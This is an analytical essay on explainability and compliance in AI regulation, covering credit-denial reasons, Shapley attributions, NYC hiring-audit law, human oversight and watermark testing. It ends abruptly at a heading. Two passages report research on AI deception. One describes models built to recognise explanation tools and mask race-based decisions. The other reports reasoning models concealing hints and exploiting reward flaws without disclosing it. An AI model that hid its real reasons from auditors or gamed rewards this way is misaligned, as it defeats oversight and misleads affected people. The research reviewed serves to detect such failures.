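For about half a century, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require those reasons to be specific and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. In the first, it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, from 2023, it warned that ticking a reason on its sample form would often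 not be enough.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer-law organization NCLC, notes that the notice withdrew 67 documents at once and did not dispute their content. The duty still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect in July 2026, and none of them removes the duty.

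Colorado's requirements, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are simpler. Banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

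### Describing, advising and justifying

An explanation can describe how a model computed its output, tell a person what to change, or justify the decision. These are different tasks.

Suppose a lender uses a model that adds up risk points, and refuses anyone who scores more than 25. An applicant who has recently missed a payment and has a high card balance scores 30. The lender could describe the decision by telling her that both facts raised her score and that the combination adds more points than either fact alone. It could advise her that she would have scored 10 and got the loan if her card balance had been low. To justify the decision, it would have to show that people with both problems default more often and that it is fair to refuse them for it.

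She cannot undo a missed payment, so the description gives her nothing to act on. The advice doesn't show whether the lender treated her fairly. And a lender could justify its policy with excellent statistics while misreporting how the model scored her.

| Law | Describe the computation | Say what to change | Justify the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, in plain language | Not required, but may be enough | No |
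| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, to the deployer | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No |
| US Regulation B | The main factors only | No | No |

The GDPR entry reflects a remark in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. Regulation B requires much less. Under its official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a letter may cite "length of residence" without saying it was too short.

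None of these provisions requires a company to show that its decision was right. That is mainly left to discrimination law, which has become weaker in American lending. The 2026 changes that Cooley describes removed Regulation B's "effects test," under which a lender might have to justify a neutral-looking factor that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Rejected applicants can still learn which factors counted, but they have lost one way to make the lender justify them.

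### How Shapley values divide a score

The usual tool for describing a complex model is feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted the formula to machine learning in 2017.

Call the missed payment A and the high card balance B. Compared with an applicant who has neither, A alone adds 10 risk points, B alone adds 0, and both together add 30. The difficulty is how to share the extra 20 points that appear only when A and B occur together. Shapley's method introduces the factors in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

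- If A comes first, it adds 10, and B then adds 20.
- If B comes first, it adds 0, and A then adds 30.

A's average is (10 + 30) ÷ 2, or 20 points. B's is (20 + 0) ÷ 2, or 10. The shares add up to 30, and A looks like the main reason for the refusal.

For *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is a group of factors that excludes *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the factors in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly those factors come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group. The sum runs over every possible *S*.

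Shapley proved that this is the only division that obeys a few reasonable rules. For example, interchangeable factors must get equal shares, and a factor that never affects the result must get nothing. But the rules do not determine the baseline, the imaginary applicant the real one is compared with. If the baseline applicant has also missed a payment but has a low card balance, the two differ only in B, so when the score rises from 10 to 30, B gets all 20 points.

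Software often averages over a sample of past applicants. Suppose half of them had neither problem and half had only missed a payment:

| Baseline | Credited to A, the missed payment | Credited to B, the card balance | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Half of each | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The main reason for the refusal has changed from the missed payment to the card balance, although the model and the applicant are the same. Each answer is correct for a different comparison, so a law that requires the "principal" reasons without specifying a comparison lets the lender choose which one to use.

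To calculate what happens without a factor, the software has to replace its value with another, which may produce an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The number of groups of factors doubles with each new factor, so twenty factors produce over a million groups. General-purpose tools therefore estimate the shares from a sample. Faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including decision trees, but they still need a baseline.

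A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have reversed a decision, such as "You would have been approved with a low card balance." Such explanations are easier to check because an inspector can change the input and run the model again. A company can still choose an unhelpful one, since many changes might reverse the same decision, but it cannot easily defend one that fails this test.

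### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods also give conflicting answers in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree. The researchers then compared six popular methods on models for tasks that included predicting credit risk and reoffending, and found that the methods often chose different top factors or ranked them differently. Most practitioners who were shown conflicting explanations of the same prediction fell back on a favorite method or a rule of thumb, or did not know which to believe.

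Disagreement alone does not show that a method is wrong, since the methods may be measuring different things. A better test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. The study replaced the model's learned settings with random ones, layer by layer. Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing much the same pictures even when the model's upper layers were random. Those pictures mostly traced edges in the image, so they looked sensible whatever the model had learned. The pictures from simpler methods did change, so a basic test can separate bad methods from better ones.

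Companies can also rig an explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that judged real people entirely by race or another sensitive characteristic. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by feeding it altered versions of a person's data, which often look unlike any real person's. The researchers trained their models to recognize these artificial records and judge them by a harmless factor, so the tools often reported that factor as the main reason. Volkswagen's engines similarly cheated emissions tests by detecting when they were being tested. An auditor who had only the explanations could have certified a model that judged real applicants by race.

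These studies are several years old, and developers have since fixed some of the weaknesses. But better engineering cannot determine which baseline to use, because that depends on what the person asking wants to know.

### Reasons that language models give for their answers

A language model can produce written explanations of its answers, and reasoning models write out their working before they answer. A lender could use such a model to assess an application and draft the refusal letter. The letter would probably be clearer than a table of Shapley values, but the reasons in it might not be the ones that determined the decision.

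Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer or a correct answer hidden in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings with a flaw that the models could exploit to earn rewards. In most of these settings, the models exploited the flaw almost every time but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

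Other measurements from 2025 are more favorable. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans found that R1 described the influence of one kind of hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that did not reason first. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues gave models no hints. They asked pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and counted the pairs in which a model gave the same answer to both and invented a justification each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, did so in 0.04%.

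The results differ so much because the tests measure different things. A model can adopt a professor's suggestion without writing out any reasoning, so it can easily leave the suggestion out of its explanation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues that they could use only by working through several steps. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' written reasoning almost always revealed these clues.

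Credit decisions are probably closer to the professor's suggestion. A postcode or a foreign-sounding name could sway a model without any long calculation, and these are the influences a rejected applicant most needs to know about. Companies have replaced the models in these experiments with much more capable ones, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still practical for regulators, who can change one detail in an application, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

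### Reason codes and generic notices

Most American lenders explain refusals with reason codes, standard phrases that correspond to factors in a scoring model. FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in the United States, supplies phrases such as "too many inquiries last 12 months". A typical letter lists up to four reasons, because Regulation B's commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The bureau's sample form has a checklist with entries such as "limited credit experience" and "excessive obligations in relation to income".

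These codes suit a simple scorecard, in which each phrase matches a line of the calculation, but they fit a modern model less well because its inputs may have no equivalent on the list. The withdrawn 2023 circular gave the example of a lender whose algorithm refused people because of their profession. Ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably have broken the law, because it doesn't give the actual reason. It also misleads applicants, so a musician refused because of her profession may spend a year trying to earn more.

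Regulation B's commentary also lets lenders choose the baseline for selecting reasons. They may compare an applicant's result on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed or with the average for all applicants. Two lenders with the same scorecard can therefore lawfully send the same person different main reasons.

Outsiders know little about how accurate these letters are, because lenders send them privately and keep their models secret. The closest thing to a public audit is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), in which FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and Stanford researchers tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably found factors that drove a refusal, but none performed best on every model and task. The study shows that lenders can produce reasonably accurate reasons for complex models if they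 choose and test their tools carefully, but not how many lenders do this.

European companies have no standard list of codes, and Dun & Bradstreet's generic answer of "equal weighting" did not let CK work out why she had been refused or what would have helped. The City of Vienna accepted this answer even after a court had found it inadequate. Critics of early mandates predict this outcome, in which a public authority treats the existence of an explanation as compliance. The EU court, however, did not defer to the company, and its ruling makes such answers harder to defend. But the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian judgment, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

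Under the AI Act, providers will probably turn to the same attribution tools. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, recommends explainability techniques to make a system's operation transparent and its output easier to interpret. If a provider installs a tool and a deployer passes on its rankings without testing them, both can document compliance while the affected person learns little. That would be means–ends decoupling, as with text watermarks that most readers cannot check.

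### Models simple enough to explain exactly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that companies create much of this problem themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. She wants companies to use models that people can read directly.

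One of Rudin's example models predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. For a 2018 competition organized by FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model from the records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. It predicted repayment about as well as the black boxes the team tried.

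Rudin's evidence is good for problems like these, where the data are a moderate number of meaningful facts about each person. It doesn't extend to systems that interpret images or free text, for which nobody has equally readable models of comparable accuracy. A lender that uses hundreds of variables might lose some accuracy by switching to a readable model. Even a small loss matters when it means refusing people who would have repaid, though lenders have an interest in exaggerating the loss.

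A simple model makes it clear how the computer reached its result, but the lender still has to choose which reasons to give as the main ones. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for the length of her credit history and 15 for her card balances. People who barely pass average 14 and 25, so compared with them, her biggest shortfall is on balances. All applicants average 22 and 20, so compared with the whole group, her biggest shortfall is on history. The lender could avoid the choice by sending her the whole scorecard if it has only ten factors, but a list of a thousand would be useless to her.

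Rudin's argument also suggests that a strict duty to explain can lead companies to use models they can explain. A lender that cannot explain its model can often switch to one that it can, whereas no provider can remove the limits that watermarking mandates run into. The withdrawn 2022 circular told lenders not to use algorithms whose decisions they could not give reasons for. The EU court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse puts similar pressure on companies, but only if regulators check whether the explanations are true. Otherwise, a company can keep the complex model and attach a plausible explanation.

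### What an imperfect explanation is good for

An imperfect explanation of a model's decision can still help someone challenge a mistake. If a denial letter cites an unpaid debt that the applicant never had, she can dispute the debt, even if the model gave more weight to something else. Such errors are common enough to matter. In a study the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, about 1,000 Americans checked their credit reports. Roughly one in five had a mistake that a credit bureau then corrected, and about one in 20 had a mistake that could have made borrowing more expensive.

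CK's case shows that even a false explanation can be useful. Dun & Bradstreet told her that she had very good credit, which contradicted the refusal, and the Vienna court treated the contradiction as a sign that the company's information was wrong. A vaguer answer would have been harder for her to challenge. Regulators who want explanations that people can contest should therefore require specific claims about data and outcomes that people can check against the facts.

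Colorado's duty to show customers the data fits this purpose well. A bank can comply without working out how much each piece of data affected the decision, and a customer can recognize a wrong address or a debt that isn't hers. Some data, such as a score that another company calculated, will be harder to judge, and the customer may need that company's explanation too.

Disclosing the data helps much less when the data are correct and the model is at fault. An applicant can see that the bank has her postcode right, but she cannot tell from her own file that the model penalizes everyone who lives there. Finding that out requires comparing many people's results, which regulators and researchers can do but a single applicant usually cannot. A right to contest a decision also depends on someone at the company being willing and able to change it.

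## Whether symbolic compliance holds back real progress

Critics of early mandates argue that a safety measure that does little may delay something better, which is a more serious charge than wasting effort. This could happen in three ways, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Compliance work takes money and staff from better measures | Firms under the rule cut promising safety work, while similar firms outside it do not |
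| A rule on the books removes the pressure for further action | Places with a weak rule later do less than similar places that had no rule |
| A visible measure gives people false reassurance | People who see the measure trust things they should not, compared with people who do not see it |

The evidence is strongest for false reassurance, because researchers can test it in a ten-minute experiment. The other two claims concern what firms and governments would have done over several years without the rule, which is much harder to find out.

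### Money and staff

Bromley and Powell expected firms to divert resources into monitoring activities whose results are unclear, but there is very little direct evidence that AI companies have done so. Deng and colleagues found a lack of training and support, which might mean that paperwork is using up the budget or that the budget was always small. It is hard to tell which from interviews, and Deng and colleagues call for research that follows companies over time. Their search also ended in August 2025, a year before the EU's marking duty began.

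Some measures are more likely than others to divert resources from better ones. The SynthID-Text watermark slows a model by less than 1%, so running it uses few resources, although the engineers who build and maintain it could be working on other projects. Audits and documentation need staff time every year. Even then, a firm can divert money from a better measure only if it would otherwise have paid for one. OpenAI long withheld its text watermark, which suggests that there was little spending on marking text to divert.

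### New York City's bias audits

Research on New York City's Local Law 144 shows what symbolic compliance looks like in practice. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year, post the results online and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

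For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 of the employers that were advertising or filling jobs had published both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Outsiders cannot see how an employer uses its tool, and the law can cover one employer but not another that uses the same software differently. An employer may also have no such tool, send its notices by email, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report on a page that the students missed. When the researchers wrote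 to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful.

Some of the missing reports were probably violations. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to *Null Compliance*, several auditors in those interviews said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. They had reason to decline, since a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A federal case can cost far more than the city's fines, which the study put at no more than $547,500 a year. An employer could therefore reduce its legal risk by hiding the audit or by never commissioning one, in which case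 the law would discourage employers from measuring bias.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some companies may account for more than one of the 17. The number of actual violations is unknown because the city declined to investigate them all fully.

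The 32 companies were also an unusual group. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the department took them from lists of employers that had already published an audit. These were the employers that had most visibly tried to comply, yet the Comptroller still found possible faults in the quality of their audits, the independence of their auditors, their data and the way they posted the results. The comparison provides a lot of evidence about the city's inspections but does not cover employers that published no audit.

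### Method, scope or enforcement

So few reports appeared probably because the loose definition of a covered tool let employers decide for themselves whether they had to do anything. An immature method cannot explain the low number, because an employer can count how many men and women its software advances, and lawyers and statisticians have argued about the four-fifths rule for decades.

Weak enforcement then made it easy to decide wrongly. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources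 for the law. After the Comptroller's report, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that most of the faults were in audits that followed the rules. In at least one audit, applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. The law allows made-up test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but random scores don't show how a tool treats people.

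Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios, which can change the result. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, it advanced 45 of 140 women and the ratio falls to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case for every ratio they could and found that 70% might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

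The city also chose a poor measure for tools that score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. Auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how far above or below the median applicants score. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median while men take all of the top 20 places. The ratio of the two shares would be a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would meet no women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they were criticizing a test that their own employer would be paid to carry out.

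Auditors could have used a better measure of scores, so that fault came from the rule rather than from the state of the science. Missing demographic data is harder to fix, because applicants may not want to reveal their race. A tighter definition and regular inspections would have produced many more reports without new technology, but many of them would still have misled readers.

New York's law is therefore good evidence that compliance theater happens, but weak evidence that it prevents something better, because no one has compared the city with a similar one that had no law. Early news coverage did exaggerate what the audits proved. One outlet reported that companies would have to show that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Later coverage was far more critical, and researchers and the Comptroller drew on the published audits, poor as they were, for their criticism. If the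 law reduced the pressure for further action, it did so only partly and not for long.

### Human overseers as a safeguard

The best-developed argument that a weak safeguard makes matters worse concerns human oversight. Many governments let public bodies use algorithms in decisions about bail, welfare or child protection as long as a person can step in. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the system and does not depend on it.

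Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They often defer to a computer's advice, even after training and instructions to check it. When they overrule it, they tend to pick the wrong recommendations to overrule. Police officers in London who were testing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have erred in the other direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. In several experiments, explaining how an algorithm works did not help, and sometimes it made people trust wrong advice more.

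In one exception, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the experiments also predate today's AI systems, which can answer an official's questions about a case. But a rule that depends on competent oversight should be based on evidence that people can provide it, and Green found that policymakers rarely cited any.

He also argues that rules requiring human oversight legitimize flawed tools. The promise of a human check reassures officials and the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the caseworker or police officer who approved the decision is blamed instead of the managers who bought the software.

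Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it doesn't change sentences, and that if it does, it raises all the worries the court had hoped to avoid.

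The case shows how the expectation of human review can help a disputed tool win approval. It cannot show that Wisconsin would have rejected COMPAS, or demanded a better tool, if nobody had believed in judicial oversight. Many studies support Green's claim that people oversee algorithms poorly, but his claim that oversight lends legitimacy to flawed algorithms rests on the reasoning in policy documents and a court's opinion. To test that claim, a researcher could ask officials to decide whether to buy a flawed algorithm and tell a random half of them that a person would review its decisions.

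He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval. The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, which leaves time to gather such evidence.

### What labels do to unlabeled images

Researchers have tested false reassurance most directly with labels on AI-generated images. If platforms label only some AI images, people may take the rest for real photographs. This worry comes from an experiment on news headlines that Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020 and Nemecek and colleagues cited.

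Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Some participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated how likely each pictured event was to have happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

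Each label lowered ratings of the images that carried it by about 0.09. The same participants rated unlabeled images 0.019 higher than people who saw no labels did, an effect about a fifth as large. But the increase was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024, where more trust is a good thing. For unlabeled AI images it was 0.011, which could easily have been chance. The study was too small to determine whether these two increases differ.

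Taken at face value, these figures imply that partial labeling does more good than harm even when most AI images go unlabeled. If the side effect stayed at 0.011 however many images had labels, labeling would reduce people's average belief in AI images once it covered more than about 11% of them. With the larger figure of 0.019, the threshold would be about 17%. Instagram, the weakest platform in Indicator's March 2026 test, labeled 14%. But this calculation treats every image as equally harmful, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels.

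A larger study supports the finding that labels affect how people see unlabeled content. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labeling only some AI-generated content made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with true claims, and people seemed to take "made with AI" to mean "false".

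That confusion would remain even if labeling were perfect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, as legislators would hope, but more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Those images were correctly unlabeled, but a real image can still accompany a false claim, as when a photograph of a flood illustrates a false story about where it happened.

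Labels on text have had weaker and less consistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labeling an article lowered its perceived accuracy among a representative sample of British adults but had limited other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of the participants who were told who had supposedly written a message believed the label. The label did not significantly affect how much the message changed their views on a policy, how accurate they thought it was or whether they meant to share it.

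These experiments tested visible labels, but most readers cannot see a text watermark. A watermark could reassure them only if they knew about the law and assumed that someone was checking. The experiments also measured what people believed about posts, not what they asked of governments or companies afterwards. False reassurance harms the people it misleads, but it holds back progress only if they then stop demanding better measures.

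### How empty structures can fill up

Some scholars think that symbolic compliance can lead to real compliance. A company that sets up an office for show still has to hire someone to run it. That person has a budget, professional standards and a reason to want the job to matter. Outsiders who have heard the company's promises can complain when it breaks them. These scholars start from much the same facts as Edelman's theory that employers' structures come to define what the law requires, but they expect the structures to improve with time.

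The 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly gives some support to both views. It found little benefit from diversity training and evaluations. Employers diversified their management most broadly when they made somebody responsible for the result, through an affirmative-action plan, a committee or dedicated staff. Training and similar programs also worked better at these employers. The same course could therefore be merely symbolic at one company and useful at another, depending on whether somebody was responsible for the result.

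*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised the government they would police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it. Because plants chose whether to make the promise, the study cannot fully separate its effect from the traits of the plants that made it. The findings still suggest that self-policing can supplement inspections but not replace them.

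New York's law had little of what helped in these two studies. It required employers to publish a number but not to improve it, and the city hardly inspected anyone. Even so, *Null Compliance* argues that the law is making employers pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The law also created a market for auditors. These are early signs from a few companies, and an employer that drops its software may go back to equally biased human recruiters, whom the law does not require anyone to audit.

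AI companies have also built up staff. Deng and colleagues found growing awareness of responsible AI and more professional practices, and suggest that regulators can use the expectation of future rules to build companies' capacity. This weakens the claim that compliance work drains resources, since a rule can increase the budget for that work. But interviews with the new staff cannot show whether they make products safer.

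### A comparison that could settle it

A weak rule can be worse than a strict one but better than none, so a fair test has to compare all three. Critics usually compare weak rules with strict ones, while defenders compare them with no rule at all, and both can be right about the same law.

New York City could run part of this test. It could choose employers at random for full inspections, leave the others under the current complaint system, and compare whom the two groups hired after a few years. The comparison would include employers that stopped using automated tools, since employers might otherwise escape the test by redefining their software. Researchers would also need records of what each employer spent on testing and improving its hiring. Employers in a similar city with no such law could serve as the third group, but they would have to volunteer their data, and those that did might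 be unusually careful.

Watermarks are harder to study because a handful of companies supply most AI-written text. OpenAI turned on its watermark by default only in the EU, which shows that the law affected deployment. Comparing regions could not reveal an effect on research, however, because any improvement made for Europe would be available everywhere. Researchers could instead compare methods, since the EU code requires watermarks for longer texts but leaves forensic detection of unmarked content optional. If companies moved staff from forensic detection to watermarking after August 2026, and neither method got better at recognizing reworded text, that would be evidence that the requirement had diverted effort. If watermarks improved while forensic research continued as before, that would be evidence against the critics' view.

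The link between reassurance and political pressure would be the easiest to test. Researchers could tell a random half of a survey's participants that companies in the EU must now mark AI-written text, then ask everyone how carefully they would check a suspicious article and whether they wanted stronger rules. If those told about the law were less careful and less interested in stronger rules, critics would have direct evidence for a step in their argument that they have so far had to assume.

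## Testing whether a measure works well enough to be required

A law that makes a duty depend on performance has to settle several points before anyone runs a test:

- what the test should establish, since finding one company's watermark is a different aim from finding out whether AI wrote a text;
- the conditions in which the measure has to work, such as the length of a text and how heavily people edit it;
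- how often each kind of error may occur;
- who runs the test and chooses the test material;
- when somebody must run it again.

Each kind of error needs its own limit because which error is worse depends on the measure's purpose. Delbianco and colleagues set the stricter limit on wrongly finding a watermark, since a false accusation can damage someone's reputation. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, consider software that would automatically check whether an AI system obeys the law. They think passing an unlawful system is worse than failing a lawful one, because nobody then repairs the fault. They also warn that AI systems change so often that the results of a slow check may be out of date.

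### A watermark certificate with three verdicts

Delbianco and colleagues propose that a provider test its text watermark before release and issue a certificate stating where the mark works and where it does not. The detector would then report that the watermark is "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive" for a given text. It would work as follows:

1. The provider collects texts whose generation logs show whether they carry the watermark. It sorts them into groups by length, subject, predictability and amount of editing.
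2. The provider runs the detector on all of them, records the scores and makes no further changes to the detector.
3. When someone submits a disputed text, the software compares its score with the scores in the matching group and calculates two numbers:

*p*₀ = (1 + unmarked texts that score at least as high) ÷ (all unmarked texts + 1)

*p*₁ = (1 + marked texts that score no higher) ÷ (all marked texts + 1)

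4. If *p*₀ is 1% or less, the software rules out "unmarked". If *p*₁ is 10% or less, it rules out "marked".

Suppose the group has 999 texts of each kind:

| Unmarked texts scoring at least as high | Marked texts scoring no higher | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0.5% | 30.1% | Supported |
| 600 | 20 | 60.1% | 2.1% | Not supported |
| 49 | 199 | 5% | 20% | Inconclusive, because both remain possible |
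| 0 | 50 | 0.1% | 5.1% | Inconclusive, because neither fits well |

The limits hold because an unmarked text from the same population as the 999 is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it reaches the top 1% only 1% of the time. The last row can arise when a marked text has an unusually low score that is still far above the unmarked ones. An attack or a mismatched software version can also produce it. With fewer than 99 unmarked texts, *p*₀ could never fall to 1%, so the detector could not report a watermark as supported.

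In simulations of six groups, the rate of false attribution (ruling out "unmarked" for an unmarked text) averaged between 0.9% and 1.1%, and the rate of false exclusion (ruling out "marked" for a marked text) averaged between 9% and 10%. The false exclusion rate typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points between calibration sets of 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts, so a provider that promised 10% could easily have a rate of 12%.

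The guarantee fails if the conditions change. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on unedited text, then tested it on marked texts in which 15% of the tokens had been changed. False exclusion rose from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%. The edits had lowered the marked texts' scores to close to those of unmarked texts, so the detector confidently misclassified them.

Calibrating the detector on equally edited text brought false exclusion back to about 10%, but the detector then returned "inconclusive" for about half of the texts with 400 scorable tokens, compared with 2% without editing. Longer texts helped if their wording was fairly unpredictable. At 1,600 tokens and the same amount of editing, the detector was inconclusive for 5% of these less predictable texts and 52% of more predictable ones.

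This is a serious problem because the newspaper editor sees only the final paragraph and cannot tell how much it was edited. Delbianco and colleagues want the detector to flag texts outside the certified conditions, but a text contains no record of its editing. The editor should treat "not supported" as inconclusive unless she knows that the text is unedited.

Running many tests also raises the risk of a false accusation. If a teacher checks 100 unmarked essays at a 1% false-attribution rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 63%. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want users to decide in advance how they will correct for repeated testing.

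The certificate would tie each claim to particular versions of the model and detector, and a material change to either would require a new one. Such a certificate is more informative than a single accuracy figure. But the provider would choose the conditions and the acceptance criteria, so it could limit certification to easy cases unless a regulator specified harder ones. Delbianco and colleagues acknowledge another bad incentive: an unreliable detector gives a provider grounds to restrict access, and the provider would lose those grounds by improving it. Their evidence comes entirely from simulated text.

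### A failure rate fixed by a public authority

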